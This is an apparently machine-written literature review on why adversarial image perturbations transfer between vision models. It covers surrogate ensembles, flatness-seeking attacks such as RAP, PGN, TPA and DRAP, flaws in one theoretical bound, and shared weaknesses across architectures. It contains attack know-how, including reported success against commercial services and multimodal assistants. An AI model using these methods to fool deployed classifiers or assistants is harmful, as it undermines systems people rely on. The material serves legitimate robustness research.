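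Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, design camouflage that hides a car from object detectors, working mostly in a driving simulator. They first choose detectors whose gradients are least alike as surrogates, then combine the gradients in a way meant to resolve conflicts. With four surrogates, the camouflage succeeded in 82.1% of views on unseen convolutional detectors and 80.0% on unseen transformers. Camouflage made with two closely related surrogates, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, transferred far worse than camouflage made with more varied pairs. Performance improved as the ensemble grew from two to four detectors, but adding a fifth, whose gradients resembled those already included, helped little.

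Using varied surrogates did not guarantee better transfer. When the researchers gave an older ensemble method very different surrogates, its attacks transferred less well than those of another method that used only one surrogate. A varied pair may also do well because one member resembles the targets, not because the pair is varied. Camouflage built on the transformer Swin-T alone transferred better to convolutional detectors than camouflage built on YOLOv3 alone, and Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that Swin-T's gradients were closer to those of the convolutional detectors.

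Their conflict-resolving step makes the surrogates' gradients orthogonal and equal in length, then adds them with larger weights for the detectors that are harder to fool. This also differs from a search for agreement. For two gradients of equal length, an equally weighted sum after this transformation points in the same direction as their ordinary average. Much of the benefit may therefore come from preventing one surrogate from dominating, which is also the most likely explanation for the Encourager's gains.

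Wang and colleagues likewise conclude from their benchmark that attacks tend to transfer better when they both shape the loss landscape and diversify the ensemble. Such results make the combination plausible, but separating the two causes requires an experiment that varies them independently. The experimenter would build ensembles of the same size, some from similar models and some from varied ones, and match them on how well each member transfers alone and how closely the nearest member resembles the target. Each ensemble would then serve as the surrogate for two attacks, one that seeks gradient agreement and one that does not, with the same number of gradients, equal weight for every model and the same total change to the image.

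If only variety matters, attacks on varied ensembles should transfer better whether or not they seek agreement. If only agreement matters, the agreement-seeking attack should transfer better on both kinds of ensemble. If the attacker needs both, seeking agreement should help much more on varied ensembles, because similar models already agree for reasons that may not apply to a different target. Liu and colleagues' camouflage study comes close to this design, since it compares similar with varied pairs under one way of combining gradients, and several ways of combining them on one varied ensemble. It doesn't test similar surrogates without conflict resolution, so the size of any interaction remains unknown.

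## Whether flatness makes an attack transfer

Many researchers believe that an adversarial example transfers better if it lies in a flat region of the surrogate's loss. *Transferability Bound Theory* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2023) derives a bound on how much effectiveness an attack can lose between surrogate and target, and concludes that flatness does not guarantee transfer. Yet the attack built from this bound also searches for flat regions. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, partly because researchers use "flatness" for several different quantities.

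### Five quantities called flatness

Reverse adversarial perturbation, or RAP, measures how far the attack loss can rise within a distance ρ of the picture:

$$\max_{\|e\|_\infty \le \rho}\,\big[L(x+e) - L(x)\big].$$

RAP minimises the worst loss in the neighbourhood, which is the sum of $L(x)$ and this rise. MI-SAM has the same aim but takes one uphill step to find the worst point instead of RAP's several.

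Penalising gradient norm (PGN) measures the slope of the loss $L$. It minimises $L(x) + \lambda\|\nabla L(x')\|_2$, where $x'$ is a random picture near $x$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, look at the whole neighbourhood. Their attack, NCS, draws random shifts $u$ and minimises the average of $L(x+u)$ plus λ times its standard deviation, after moving each sample a little way towards a worse point. They later developed NCS into an attack called MEF, for maximin expected flatness. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, write MEF's measure as

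$$\max_{\|e\| \le \rho}\,\mathbb{E}_u\big[L(x+e+u) - L(x)\big],$$

which is the average rise over the worst-placed neighbourhood. Chen and colleagues' definition of a common weakness uses curvature, $\|H\|_F$. The fifth kind of flatness concerns the surrogate's weights and not the picture at all.

In a very small neighbourhood, the loss is approximately linear with gradient $g$, and RAP, PGN and NCS penalise nearly the same thing. The largest rise in loss, which RAP penalises, is then $\rho\sum_j|g_j|$. For independent shifts of up to $\xi$ per pixel, the standard deviation of the loss in NCS is $\xi\|g\|_2/\sqrt{3}$, a constant multiple of PGN's penalty. Qiu and colleagues prove that NCS reduces to PGN when the neighbourhood is small and the samples stay at their initial positions, and to RAP when there is only one sample and it can move as far as RAP's search allows.

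The measures can give conflicting results in a larger neighbourhood. Suppose the neighbourhood extends 0.5 to either side of a one-dimensional picture. Picture A lies on a straight slope of 2, and picture B lies at the bottom of a valley with curvature 4.

| Measure | A | B | Flatter picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst rise nearby | 1.0 | 0.5 | B |
| Slope at the picture | 2 | 0 | B |
| Steepest slope nearby | 2 | 2 | neither |
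| Average rise nearby | 0 | 0.17 | A |
| Curvature | 0 | 4 | A |

Attacks that use these measures often transfer well. Qiu and colleagues report that NCS beat the best earlier attack with half the computation. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, PGN averaged 70.6% and MEF 77.5%, compared with 38.3% for MI-FGSM. However, OPS, an attack that transforms its input images, reached 91.2%.

### Flat weights and the problem of scale

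An attacker can also use a surrogate whose weights lie in a flat region, either by training it with SAM in Foret and colleagues' original form or by applying LGV (large geometric vicinity). LGV trains an already trained network further at a high learning rate and saves the weights $w_1, \dots, w_K$ along the way. The attacker then minimises the average attack loss over all $K$ versions. Zheng and colleagues collected versions of their surrogates in a similar way, and their attack transferred better as they raised the number per network from none to 40. But each extra version also added another update to the picture.

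How flat a network's loss is in its weights is related to how flat it is in the picture. If the first layer multiplies the picture $x$ by a matrix $W$, changing $W$ to $W+E$ has the same effect as changing $x$ to $x+\delta$ whenever $Ex = W\delta$. In a fully connected layer, such an $E$ exists for every $\delta$. So if small changes to these weights barely change the surrogate's loss at a given picture, small changes to that picture barely change it either. However, SAM flattens the loss on training pictures, most of which the network labels correctly. The attacker needs the loss to be flat at an altered picture that the network gets wrong, and flatness on the training pictures does not guarantee this.

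Flatness in weights also faces the well-known objection that the same function can look sharp or flat, depending on its weights. For example, if both weights in the network $f(x) = w_2\max(0, w_1x)$ equal 1, changing $w_1$ to 10 and $w_2$ to 0.1 leaves the output unchanged for every input. At $x = 1$, though, the output becomes ten times as sensitive to $w_2$ and a tenth as sensitive to $w_1$. Fan and colleagues cite work by Dinh and colleagues showing that a network's loss can be sharp in its weights even when the network does well on new data.

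This objection does not apply to flatness with respect to the input image. The slope and curvature of $f$ with respect to $x$ depend only on the function, which rescaling the weights does not change. The perturbation budget also fixes the unit for measuring changes to a pixel.

Measured flatness still depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten changes the loss but not the network's answers, so success rates stay the same. For a picture with two possible labels and an original margin of −1, the slope of the attack loss, measured against the original margin, rises from 0.73 to 10.0, while the size of its curvature falls from 0.197 to 0.0045. The network is now 14 times as sharp by slope but 43 times as flat by curvature. Researchers therefore have to put two networks' logits on a common scale before comparing their flatness.

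### The bound of Fan and colleagues

Fan and colleagues work with the classification loss, so here higher is better for the attacker. Let $\ell_S$ and $\ell_T$ be the losses on the surrogate and the target, and let $D = \ell_T - \ell_S$ be the difference between them. For a natural picture $x$ and a change δ, they bound the average of $D^2$ at the altered picture by the sum of three parts:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}\big[D(x+\delta)^2\big] \le\;& \mathbb{E}\big[D(x)^2 + C\|\delta\|^2\|\nabla D(x)\|^2\big] && \text{(model difference)}\\ &+ (1+C)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\delta\|^2\|\nabla L(x+\delta)\|^2\big] && \text{(gradient)}\\ &+ 2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\delta\|^2\sum_i\big|\partial_i^2 L(x+\delta)\big|\Big] && \text{(curvature)}\end{aligned}$$

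The averages are taken over natural pictures, $L$ is the surrogate's attack loss, and $C$ depends on how quickly the probability of a picture changes as its pixels change. The model-difference part compares the two networks on the unaltered picture, so the attacker can do little to change it once the surrogate is fixed. The gradient and curvature parts depend on where the attack ends.

The theorem covers small changes δ and rests on five assumptions:

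1. The probability density of natural pictures is continuous and has an upper limit.
2. The gradient of that density also has an upper limit.
3. An altered picture is no more probable in nature than the original.
4. The altered picture's classification loss is no higher on the target than on the surrogate.
5. The surrogate is built like a ResNet, from linear layers followed by ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero.

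A bounded function can be arbitrarily steep, so the second assumption does not follow from the first, although Fan and colleagues present it as a consequence. The third and fourth are plausible for a typical attack. The attacker can satisfy the fifth by choosing a suitable surrogate.

If K is the sum of the three parts, the average size of $D$ is at most $\sqrt{K}$. On average, then,

$$\ell_T \ge \ell_S - \sqrt{K}.$$

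If K = 4, an attack with a loss of 5 on the surrogate has a loss of at least 3 on the target. Fan and colleagues print a version with squares, $\ell_T^2 \ge |\ell_S^2 - K|$, which is wrong. For example, when the surrogate loss is 2, the target loss is 1 and K = 1, the difference between the losses is within the bound, but the printed formula gives $1 \ge 3$.

The case against flatness comes from the curvature part. An attacker who minimises only the gradient may reach a picture with high curvature, which may make K large. Fan and colleagues illustrate this with the function $\sin(x^2)$. Its slope is zero at x = 0, where its curvature is 2, and again at about x = 1.25, where its curvature has a magnitude of 6.3. The sum of the magnitudes of slope and curvature is smallest near x = 0.81, where the curvature is zero and the slope is 1.28. Minimising the slope alone therefore does not minimise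 the sum. The example contains only one function, though, so it doesn't test whether curvature affects transfer between two models.

The proof gives little reason to think that flatness makes an attack transfer. To bound the squared difference between the two models' gradients, Fan and colleagues expand it, which produces the term $-2\,\nabla L_T\cdot\nabla L_S$. They assume that this dot product is never negative, on the grounds that adversarial examples often transfer. This is a sixth assumption, of gradient alignment, and it means that the term cannot raise the total, so the bound would still hold if they dropped it. Instead, they replace the term with an expression in second derivatives that, by their own argument, is never positive, and then take its absolute value. The curvature part enters the bound only because this last step loosens it.

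Two other steps in the proof need repair. To square $D$, the proof splits it into two pieces and adds their squares, but leaves out twice their product. If both pieces equal 1, the square is 4, but the proof gives 2. Doubling the right-hand side would fix this. The second problem is the constant $C$, which is the largest ratio of $p(x)$ to $p(x+\delta)$, where $p$ is the density of natural images. The third assumption makes that ratio at least 1, but the printed formula for $C$ never exceeds 1.

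Even a corrected bound would be loose at the usual budget. If an attack changes all 150,528 values by 16/255, $\|\delta\|^2$ is about 593. A gradient of length 0.1 then adds about 12 to K when C = 1, which alone would allow the target's loss to fall 3.4 below the surrogate's. Fan and colleagues reply that attacks take small steps, for which their approximation is accurate. But after the first step, the model-difference part would have to compare the networks on an image the attack has already altered, where they may no longer agree.

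Their conclusion still holds for two simpler reasons, shown in the earlier example with two valleys. A flat valley can be too shallow for the attack to fool any target, and the target may have no valley there. Flatness is therefore not sufficient for transfer, but it may still help. In Fan and colleagues' own bound, a smaller gradient lowers K if everything else stays the same.

### An attack built from the bound

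Fan and colleagues turned the bound into an attack called TPA, for theoretically provable attack. Computing second derivatives would be too slow, so TPA penalises the gradient at many points around the picture:

$$\min_x\; L(x) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\Delta\big[\|\nabla L(x+\Delta)\|_2\big].$$

The shifts Δ are random and as large as the perturbation budget. Fan and colleagues argue that if the gradient is near zero everywhere in a region, the curvature must be near zero too. This is true if the gradient is exactly zero throughout the region, but not necessarily if it is only close to zero. For example, the function $0.0001\sin(100x)$ has a slope of at most 0.01 but a curvature of up to 1. A sine wave with a higher frequency and a smaller amplitude can have the same maximum slope and a far higher curvature.

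Fan and colleagues distinguish TPA from earlier attacks, which they say penalise the gradient only at the picture itself. But PGN, according to Qiu and colleagues' formula, already penalises the gradient at random nearby pictures. Zheng and colleagues put the two attacks in the same category, with PGN lowering the largest nearby gradient and TPA lowering the average. TPA is therefore a flatness-seeking attack, and its success supports the view that flatness helps attacks transfer. Fan and colleagues did not include PGN among their baselines.

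In untargeted tests by Fan and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, TPA had an average success rate of 97.8% on thirteen other networks, including 93.5% and 91.0% on two transformers. The next best attack, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the picture, averaged 92.0%, with 82.3% and 77.1% on the transformers. TPA also led on all eleven networks with robust training. In targeted attacks, it had the highest rate on each of eight networks, ranging from 9.8% to 31.9%. Fan and colleagues drew their 10,000 pictures at random, so the untargeted rates may include mistakes that the networks would have made without an attack.

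They also tried 100 of these pictures on commercial services. A volunteer, who did not know which pictures had been altered, rated each answer from 1 (totally wrong) to 5 (precise). Ratings of 1 and 2 counted as successes, though a 2 covers small errors, such as calling trees flowers. By this measure, TPA succeeded on 79% of pictures for Google's image classifier, 69% for its object detector, 56% for GPT-4, 62% for Claude 3, and 72 to 92% for four image search engines. Fan and colleagues give no ratings for unaltered pictures or for a competing attack, so we cannot tell from these results how much the search for flatness contributed.

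Zheng and colleagues later tested many of the same attacks with five surrogates, 31 targets and a budget of only 4/255. The table compares the average success rates, in per cent.

| Attack | Fan and colleagues: one surrogate, 16/255 | Zheng and colleagues: five surrogates, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM (momentum) | 73.1 | 30.1 |
| Variance tuning | 80.1 | 24.2 |
| SSA (changes frequencies) | 83.9 | 35.8 |
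| RAP | 89.1 | 25.4 |
| TPA | 97.8 | 28.2 |

Lower success rates are expected with a smaller budget and harder targets, but the order of the attacks also changed. RAP and TPA fell from well above momentum to below it, so TPA's large lead does not hold under all conditions. RAP beat the plain iterated attack, at 22.2%, by only about three points, though it took twice as many steps. PGN did better than momentum, at 34.5%, and MEF equalled it at 30.1%. The settings differed in too many ways to say which difference caused the reversal. For instance, a step size of half the budget may suit some attacks better than others.

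### Flatness or averaging

Flatness-seeking attacks usually compute more gradients than ordinary attacks and average many of them. This averaging alone could explain their success, since variance tuning, which works by averaging gradients over a neighbourhood, also transfers well.

PGN shows how closely the two are linked. To avoid second derivatives, it compares the gradient $g$ at a nearby picture with the gradient $g^+$ a short distance k uphill from there. At that nearby picture, the gradient of the penalised loss is approximately

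$$\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{k}\Big)\,g + \frac{\lambda}{k}\,g^+ .$$

If λ = k, only $g^+$ remains, the gradient that SAM uses. If λ = k/2, the result is a plain average of the two gradients. PGN commonly uses this even split with 20 random samples per step, so each step averages 40 gradients.

NCS penalises unevenness even less. In the published settings, the standard deviation has a weight of about 0.0006, compared with 1 for the average loss, so in practice NCS lowers the average loss at 20 nearby points chosen to be slightly unfavourable.

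*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks such as PGN can stop in regions of *deceptive flatness*, which look flat but have sharp changes in loss around them. It proposes combining RAP's worst rise in loss with the steepest nearby gradient multiplied by the neighbourhood's radius. By the paper's own definitions, however, the combination should add little. The loss cannot rise by more than the distance travelled times the steepest slope on the way, so a neighbourhood with no steep gradient has no sharp rise either. Deceptive flatness can still occur in practice, because an attack checks only a few points or searches too small a neighbourhood.

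Zhang and colleagues' attack, AFA, computes four gradients for each random sample and uses two differences between them to represent flatness. A version that used only the gradient at the sample and these differences did much worse than the final version, which also adds the other three gradients directly. Zhang and colleagues explain that the simpler version could reverse direction late in the attack. Both versions compute the same four gradients, so this is one of the few ablations that hold computation fixed. The published settings give the four gradients weights between 0.998 and 1.002, so the final version is almost exactly an average of them, and the gain came from this averaging.

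Their main comparison also fits this explanation. The table shows the success rates, in per cent, of attacks built on Inception v3 and the number of gradients per picture that the published settings imply.

| Attack | Gradients | Six other standard convolutional networks | Four adversarially trained networks | A vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | 3,400 | 79.0 | 19.3 | 23.7 |
| NCS | 200 | 78.8 | 49.5 | 39.4 |
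| PGN | 400 | 87.0 | 62.1 | 50.7 |
| AFA | 800 | 91.9 | 68.2 | 56.7 |

Among the three attacks that average gradients, success rises with the number averaged. RAP computes far more gradients but uses most of them to find a single worst point, and it does much worse on adversarially trained networks and the transformer, so extra computation is not enough by itself. Zhang and colleagues also plotted the surrogate's loss around a few adversarial examples and found the flattest peaks with AFA. Averaging over a neighbourhood would tend to produce such peaks whether or not they cause the better transfer.

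The best evidence for flatness as a cause comes from TPA. Its penalty is much stronger than those in the other attacks, with published settings that give the average difference between $g^+$ and $g$ a weight of 100, compared with 1 for the gradient at the picture itself. Fan and colleagues varied the penalty λ from 0.1 to 10 with a fixed number of samples, so every version computed 21 gradients per step. Success first rose with λ and then fell. They attribute the fall to weighting flatness so heavily that the attack no longer fools the surrogate, which matches the trade-off between flatness and depth in the two-valley example. They also widened the neighbourhood without computing more gradients, and transfer improved almost throughout.

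In the same paper, variance tuning with its usual 20 samples also uses 21 gradients per step, but it averaged 80.1%, compared with 97.8% for TPA. So penalising the slope can do better than averaging alone with the same amount of computation. Neither comparison keeps the total change to the picture equal or reports how flat the loss was around the final pictures, and both come from the setting in which TPA did best.

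### Flatness when surrogates and targets differ

Zheng and colleagues offer a theoretical case for flatness that also allows for differences between surrogates and targets. Some of them had developed RAP and wanted to explain when it should work. Let $R_T(x)$ be the average attack loss over all possible targets, and $\hat R_S(x)$ the average over the surrogates the attacker actually has. Lower is again better for the attacker. Their bound, which holds with high probability, is

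$$R_T(x) \le \hat R_S(x) + \underbrace{\max_{\|e\|_2\le\rho}\hat R_S(x+e) - \hat R_S(x)}_{\text{sharpness}} + \frac{1}{c_1}D_r + c_2\,r + \varepsilon .$$

The term $D_r$ measures how differently surrogates and targets respond to altered pictures that fool the surrogates well, meaning those with an average surrogate loss of at most r. In the simplest version, it is the largest gap between the average target loss and the average surrogate loss on any such picture. Differences on other pictures do not matter, since an attacker would not choose them. The last term, ε, accounts for the finite number of surrogates. It shrinks as the attacker adds independent surrogates and grows with the number of pixels.

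A larger $c_1$ reduces the weight of the discrepancy but requires a larger $c_2$. In a version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, $c_2$ must be at least 0.72 when $c_1 = 1$. Raising $c_1$ to 2 halves the weight of the discrepancy, but $c_2$ must then be at least 2.19. The increase is worthwhile only if r is small, meaning that the attack fools the surrogates very well.

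The surrogate loss and the sharpness add up to the worst surrogate loss within ρ, which RAP minimises. The theorem therefore gives RAP the theoretical support it had lacked, provided that the discrepancy is small. But it gives only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that a sharper picture transfers worse. The attacker also cannot measure $D_r$, which depends on unknown targets. The simplest version of the theorem requires a loss between 0 and 1, whereas $\log p_y$, which the attack minimises in practice, is negative and has no lower limit.

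The practical result is an attack called DRAP, which combines flatness with varied surrogates. Zheng and colleagues started with five networks: two standard convolutional networks, a standard transformer, and one adversarially trained network of each kind. They trained each for 40 more epochs and saved a version after every epoch, giving 200 surrogates. These come from only five training runs, so they are far from the independent samples that the theorem assumes.

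DRAP also changes how RAP looks for the worst nearby point. RAP finds one nudge $e$ that raises the average loss of all surrogates, whereas DRAP finds a separate nudge $e_k$ for each surrogate $f_k$:

$$\min_x\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\max_{\|e_k\|_\infty\le\rho} L\big(f_k(x+e_k), y\big).$$

A nudge shared by all the surrogates is a compromise between the different directions in which their losses rise, so it may miss a direction that is steep for only one of them. DRAP looks for flatness only after several rounds of ordinary steps, when the picture already fools the surrogates to some extent. Looking for flatness from the first round lowered its average success slightly, from 46.1% to 45.6%.

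In the test with 31 targets, DRAP had the highest average, 46.2%, compared with 34.5% for the Common Weakness Attack and 25.4% for RAP. SIA, which applies different transformations to different parts of the picture, averaged 45.1%. The comparison favours DRAP because it used 200 surrogates and the other attacks used five.

The ablations are more informative. Zheng and colleagues removed DRAP's search for flatness, and also replaced it with two alternatives, Flat-RAP and Flat-CWA, on the same enlarged set of surrogates. Flat-RAP uses one shared nudge and one shared update. Flat-CWA also uses a shared nudge but updates the picture on each surrogate in turn, as the Common Weakness Attack does. The table gives success rates in per cent.

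| Targets | DRAP without flatness | Flat-RAP | Flat-CWA | DRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard convolutional | 77.7 | 77.4 | 80.2 | 80.3 |
| Standard transformers | 36.3 | 47.0 | 39.0 | 42.6 |
| Adversarially trained convolutional | 24.1 | 19.9 | 23.9 | 24.9 |
| Adversarially trained transformers | 20.0 | 14.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| All 31 | 43.6 | 43.9 | 44.9 | 46.2 |

Adding flatness to DRAP raised the average by about 2.5 points. Most of the gain was on standard transformers, with almost none on adversarially trained networks. When Zheng and colleagues combined DRAP with three image transformations, flatness added between 1.1 and 2.2 points. Flat-RAP was the best attack on standard transformers but the worst on adversarially trained networks, so how an attack measures flatness across an ensemble affects which targets it fools.

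Even these modest gains may not come from flatness alone. DRAP takes five extra gradients to find each nudge, so by the published algorithm the full attack needs 1,075 gradients per picture, while the version without flatness needs 200. When Zheng and colleagues ran DRAP for 25 updates, it needed only slightly more gradients than the momentum attack and still did clearly better. That comparison nearly equalises computation, but only DRAP uses many versions of each network.

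Changing the surrogates had a much larger effect than removing flatness. When Zheng and colleagues removed all the standard convolutional surrogates but kept the search for flatness, success on standard convolutional targets fell by 32.5 points, more than ten times the drop from removing flatness. Removing the standard transformers lowered success on standard transformer targets by 7.4 points. For adversarially trained models, the same test lowered success by 1.2 points for convolutional networks and 3.6 points for transformers. Removing half of the surrogates of one kind made little difference, and keeping even a quarter was much better than keeping none.

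## Whether unrelated models share the same weaknesses

Removing the surrogates that resembled a target reduced the success of Zheng and colleagues' attack far more than removing its search for flatness did. An attack might therefore transfer either because nearly all image classifiers fail on the same altered pictures, or because the attacker's surrogates happen to include a model related to the target, meaning one with a similar design, similar training or both. A few good surrogates would endanger nearly every model if the first explanation is right, but only related models if the second is.

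When an adversarial example transfers between two models, it proves that they share at least that one failure. A failed transfer proves much less, because the models may share other failures that the attack missed.

### Why different models might fail alike

*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) traces an early explanation of why attacks transfer to Goodfellow and colleagues, who suggested that an adversarial change lines up closely with a model's weights. If two models learn similar weights for the same task, the same change should work on both.

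The similarity can be very slight. Suppose two models each compute a weighted sum of n inputs, every weight has size m, and the signs of the two models' weights agree for a fraction q of the inputs. Shifting every input by ε along the first model's signs raises the first sum by εmn. In the second model, each agreeing input adds εm and each disagreeing input subtracts it, so the sum rises by

$$\epsilon m n\,(2q - 1).$$

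If q is 0.51, the two sets of weights are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.02, and the second sum rises only 2% as much as the first. With 150,528 inputs, that rise is still nearly eight times the typical effect of random noise of the same size. This may be why attacks transferred between the networks of Liu's group even though their gradients were nearly perpendicular.

In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues extended the argument from one direction to many. Around a given picture, a model has many independent directions in which a small change causes an error. They found that these sets of directions partly overlap between models, but this finding doesn't explain why.

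Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that it comes from the data. They define a *feature* as a function φ that takes a picture and gives each label a score. Writing $\phi_y(x)$ for the score of the true label, a feature is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi_y(x)] \ge \rho,$$

and robustly useful if the score stays high after the worst change within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,\phi_y(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

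A faint texture that is common in photographs of cats and rare in photographs of dogs could be useful without being robust. Models trained on those photographs would all learn it because it helps them predict the label, so an attacker who altered it would mislead them all.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this by altering each training picture until a network gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabelling the picture to match. A picture that people still recognise as a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary ones. If the alterations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the new network should have learned nothing useful.

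Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, which has ten labels. When they chose the wrong labels at random, the new network labelled 62.0% of ordinary test pictures correctly, against 10% expected from guessing. When they always used the next class as the wrong label, so that the visible content was consistently misleading, it still reached 33.4%. The alterations therefore carried information about the labels that a second network could learn.

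### Flaws that belong to a single model

Crawford and colleagues argue that fragile features explain only some adversarial examples. They call the rest *adversarial bugs*, meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights. Following Nakkiran's 2019 experiment, they altered pictures so that one network made an error while otherwise identical networks trained from other random starting points did not. A new network trained on these pictures, again with wrong labels, scored 11.3% when the labels were random and 7.8% when they were shifted, about the same as guessing.

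To sort the examples that an ordinary attack produces, they trained four more copies of the attacked network and averaged their predictions, giving $\tilde f$. They then scored each example by

$$\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{nat}),\, \tilde f(x_{adv})\big)}{\text{average } JS \text{ between natural pictures of the two classes}},$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon distance, measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. A score near 1 means that the copies' predictions changed as much as if someone had swapped the picture for a real one from the other class. A score near 0 means that the alteration affected little beyond the attacked network. The table gives the percentage of successful examples on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10, for networks trained in three ways.

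| Budget | Ordinary training | Training with SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3 | 27.8 | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6 | 16.2 | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5 | 3.8 | 42.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 36.6 |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5 |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5 |

An attack on an ordinary network mostly exploits flaws that the copies lack when the perturbation budget is tiny, but with a larger budget it nearly always alters something that the copies also rely on. In adversarially trained networks, this shift happens at much larger budgets.

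These results suggest another reason flatness might help an attack transfer. In the examples Crawford and colleagues plotted, the loss had a sharp minimum around a bug, but curved about as much around other adversarial examples as around natural images. Searching for flat regions would then screen out flaws that only the surrogate has. This benefit should shrink as the budget grows and bugs become rare.

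Random image transformations may also screen out bugs. Crawford and colleagues randomly cropped, flipped, rotated and recoloured two kinds of adversarial examples. Of the ordinary ones, 95.1% kept their wrong label. Of those they had built not to transfer, only 3.9% did, and 85.7% went back to the true label. An attack that averages its gradients over transformed copies of an image would therefore tend to avoid bugs.

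Training a network with SAM removed many bugs but did not protect the features it had learned from the data. Altering those features took an average change of about 3.3/255 per pixel with or without SAM, compared with 13/255 after adversarial training. So SAM mainly removes flaws that a transfer attack on the network could not have used.

The scoring is lenient, because an example can score above 0.10 without making any copy give a wrong answer. This may partly explain why shared flaws look more common here than between Kurakin and colleagues' two copies of Inception v3. A more important limit is that all the copies have the same design. ResNet-50s may all learn a feature that no transformer learns, so the experiment can separate the flaws of one network from those of its family but cannot show whether different families share any.

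### Robust models resemble one another

Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on fragile features. With fewer features left to use, networks of different designs might become more alike. *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All* (Jones et al., 2022) found that similarity between architectures does increase with robustness.

*Defense That Attacks* tests how this affects transfer. The study adversarially trained 36 architectures, then used four small networks as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. The table gives the targets' average accuracy (%) under attack, where lower accuracy means better transfer.

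| Surrogates | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6 | 13.2 |

The adversarially trained networks label only 50 to 69% of unaltered pictures correctly. Against that baseline, standard surrogates lowered their accuracy fairly little, while adversarially trained surrogates lowered it a great deal. Accuracy fell to 9.0% when both networks were convolutional and to 12.0% when both were transformers. These figures and the overall average imply about 22% for the mixed pairs. Robust networks of different designs therefore share weaknesses, but fewer than robust networks of the same design. The attack's budget was 16/255, eight times the budget used in training, so these networks were robust only to much smaller changes.

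Adversarially trained surrogates also worked better against standard targets. *Defense That Attacks* explains this with maps of how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. For a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained version of one network relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard version relied on feather texture and background. An attack on the adversarially trained version has to disturb the parts of the picture that most models use. This explanation is plausible, but the maps only illustrate it.

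A change that damages the visible object could mislead any model, whether or not the models share a flaw. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that a high success rate at a perturbation budget of 16/255 may reflect such damage. They lowered the budget to 4/255 and counted only images that every model in the comparison had classified correctly before the attack. They also used a plain iterated attack to rule out a sophisticated search as the reason the attacks transferred. In these tests, similar training mattered more than similar design. Attacks still transferred between robust models of different designs, but they transferred poorly between a robust and a non-robust model of the same design.

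Their most striking result is for purifiers, which clean an image before a classifier labels it. Attacks built through one purifier succeeded against others 80.4% of the time on average, even when each pixel value could change by at most 4/255. But every system in that test used the same classifier, which the attacker knew, so the result is little evidence of whether unrelated classifiers fail alike. Wang, Zheng and colleagues reply that a shared classifier does not guarantee transfer, since attacks built through weak purifiers did poorly against stronger ones. This shows that the purifier matters, but not that the attacks would still work against a different classifier.

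### Convolutional networks and transformers

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, used transfer itself to measure how alike two models are. Let $r_{A\to B}$ be the share of adversarial examples built on model A that model B gets wrong, counting only pictures that both models label correctly when unaltered. Apart from a small floor for pairs with no transfer, their measure is

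$$\mathrm{SAT}(A,B) = \log\Big[100 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\big(r_{A\to B} + r_{B\to A}\big)\Big].$$

"Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability" measures how similar two models are by how well attacks transfer between them. It compares 69 ImageNet classifiers of similar accuracy and examines which of 13 design choices best predict that similarity. The basic architecture, such as convolutional network or transformer, mattered most. The design of the input layer mattered about as much as the choice of normalisation or activation function. Earlier studies had found that recent networks give very similar answers on natural images, so agreement on those images is a poor guide to shared weaknesses.

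Hwang and colleagues then sorted the networks into ten groups. Most of the standard ResNets were in one group, and both XCiT transformers were in another. Some groups mixed convolutional networks with transformers. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows parts of its design from transformers, was in a group of mostly transformers, and a vision transformer that divides pictures into unusually large patches was grouped with convolutional networks. A family is therefore a cluster of design choices, which the labels "convolutional network" and "transformer" describe only roughly.

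Attacks transfer well among convolutional networks. When Chen and colleagues used only VGG networks as surrogates, the Common Weakness Attack fooled DenseNet-121 in 94.5% of cases and ResNet-152 in 81.5%. When they used only DenseNets, it fooled ResNet-152 in 99.5% of cases. In medical imaging, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports success rates of 72 to 82% between convolutional networks, and 91 to 93% between transformers.

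Success rates often drop sharply when attacks transfer between convolutional networks and transformers. *NAT* (2025) describes an attack that disrupts individual neurons in VGG16, a convolutional network. With one attempt per picture, it succeeded 84.0% of the time on average across 16 architectures, but only 25.0% across seven transformers. Allowing ten attempts raised the average for transformers to 44.9%, but an attacker needs feedback from the target to keep trying until one works.

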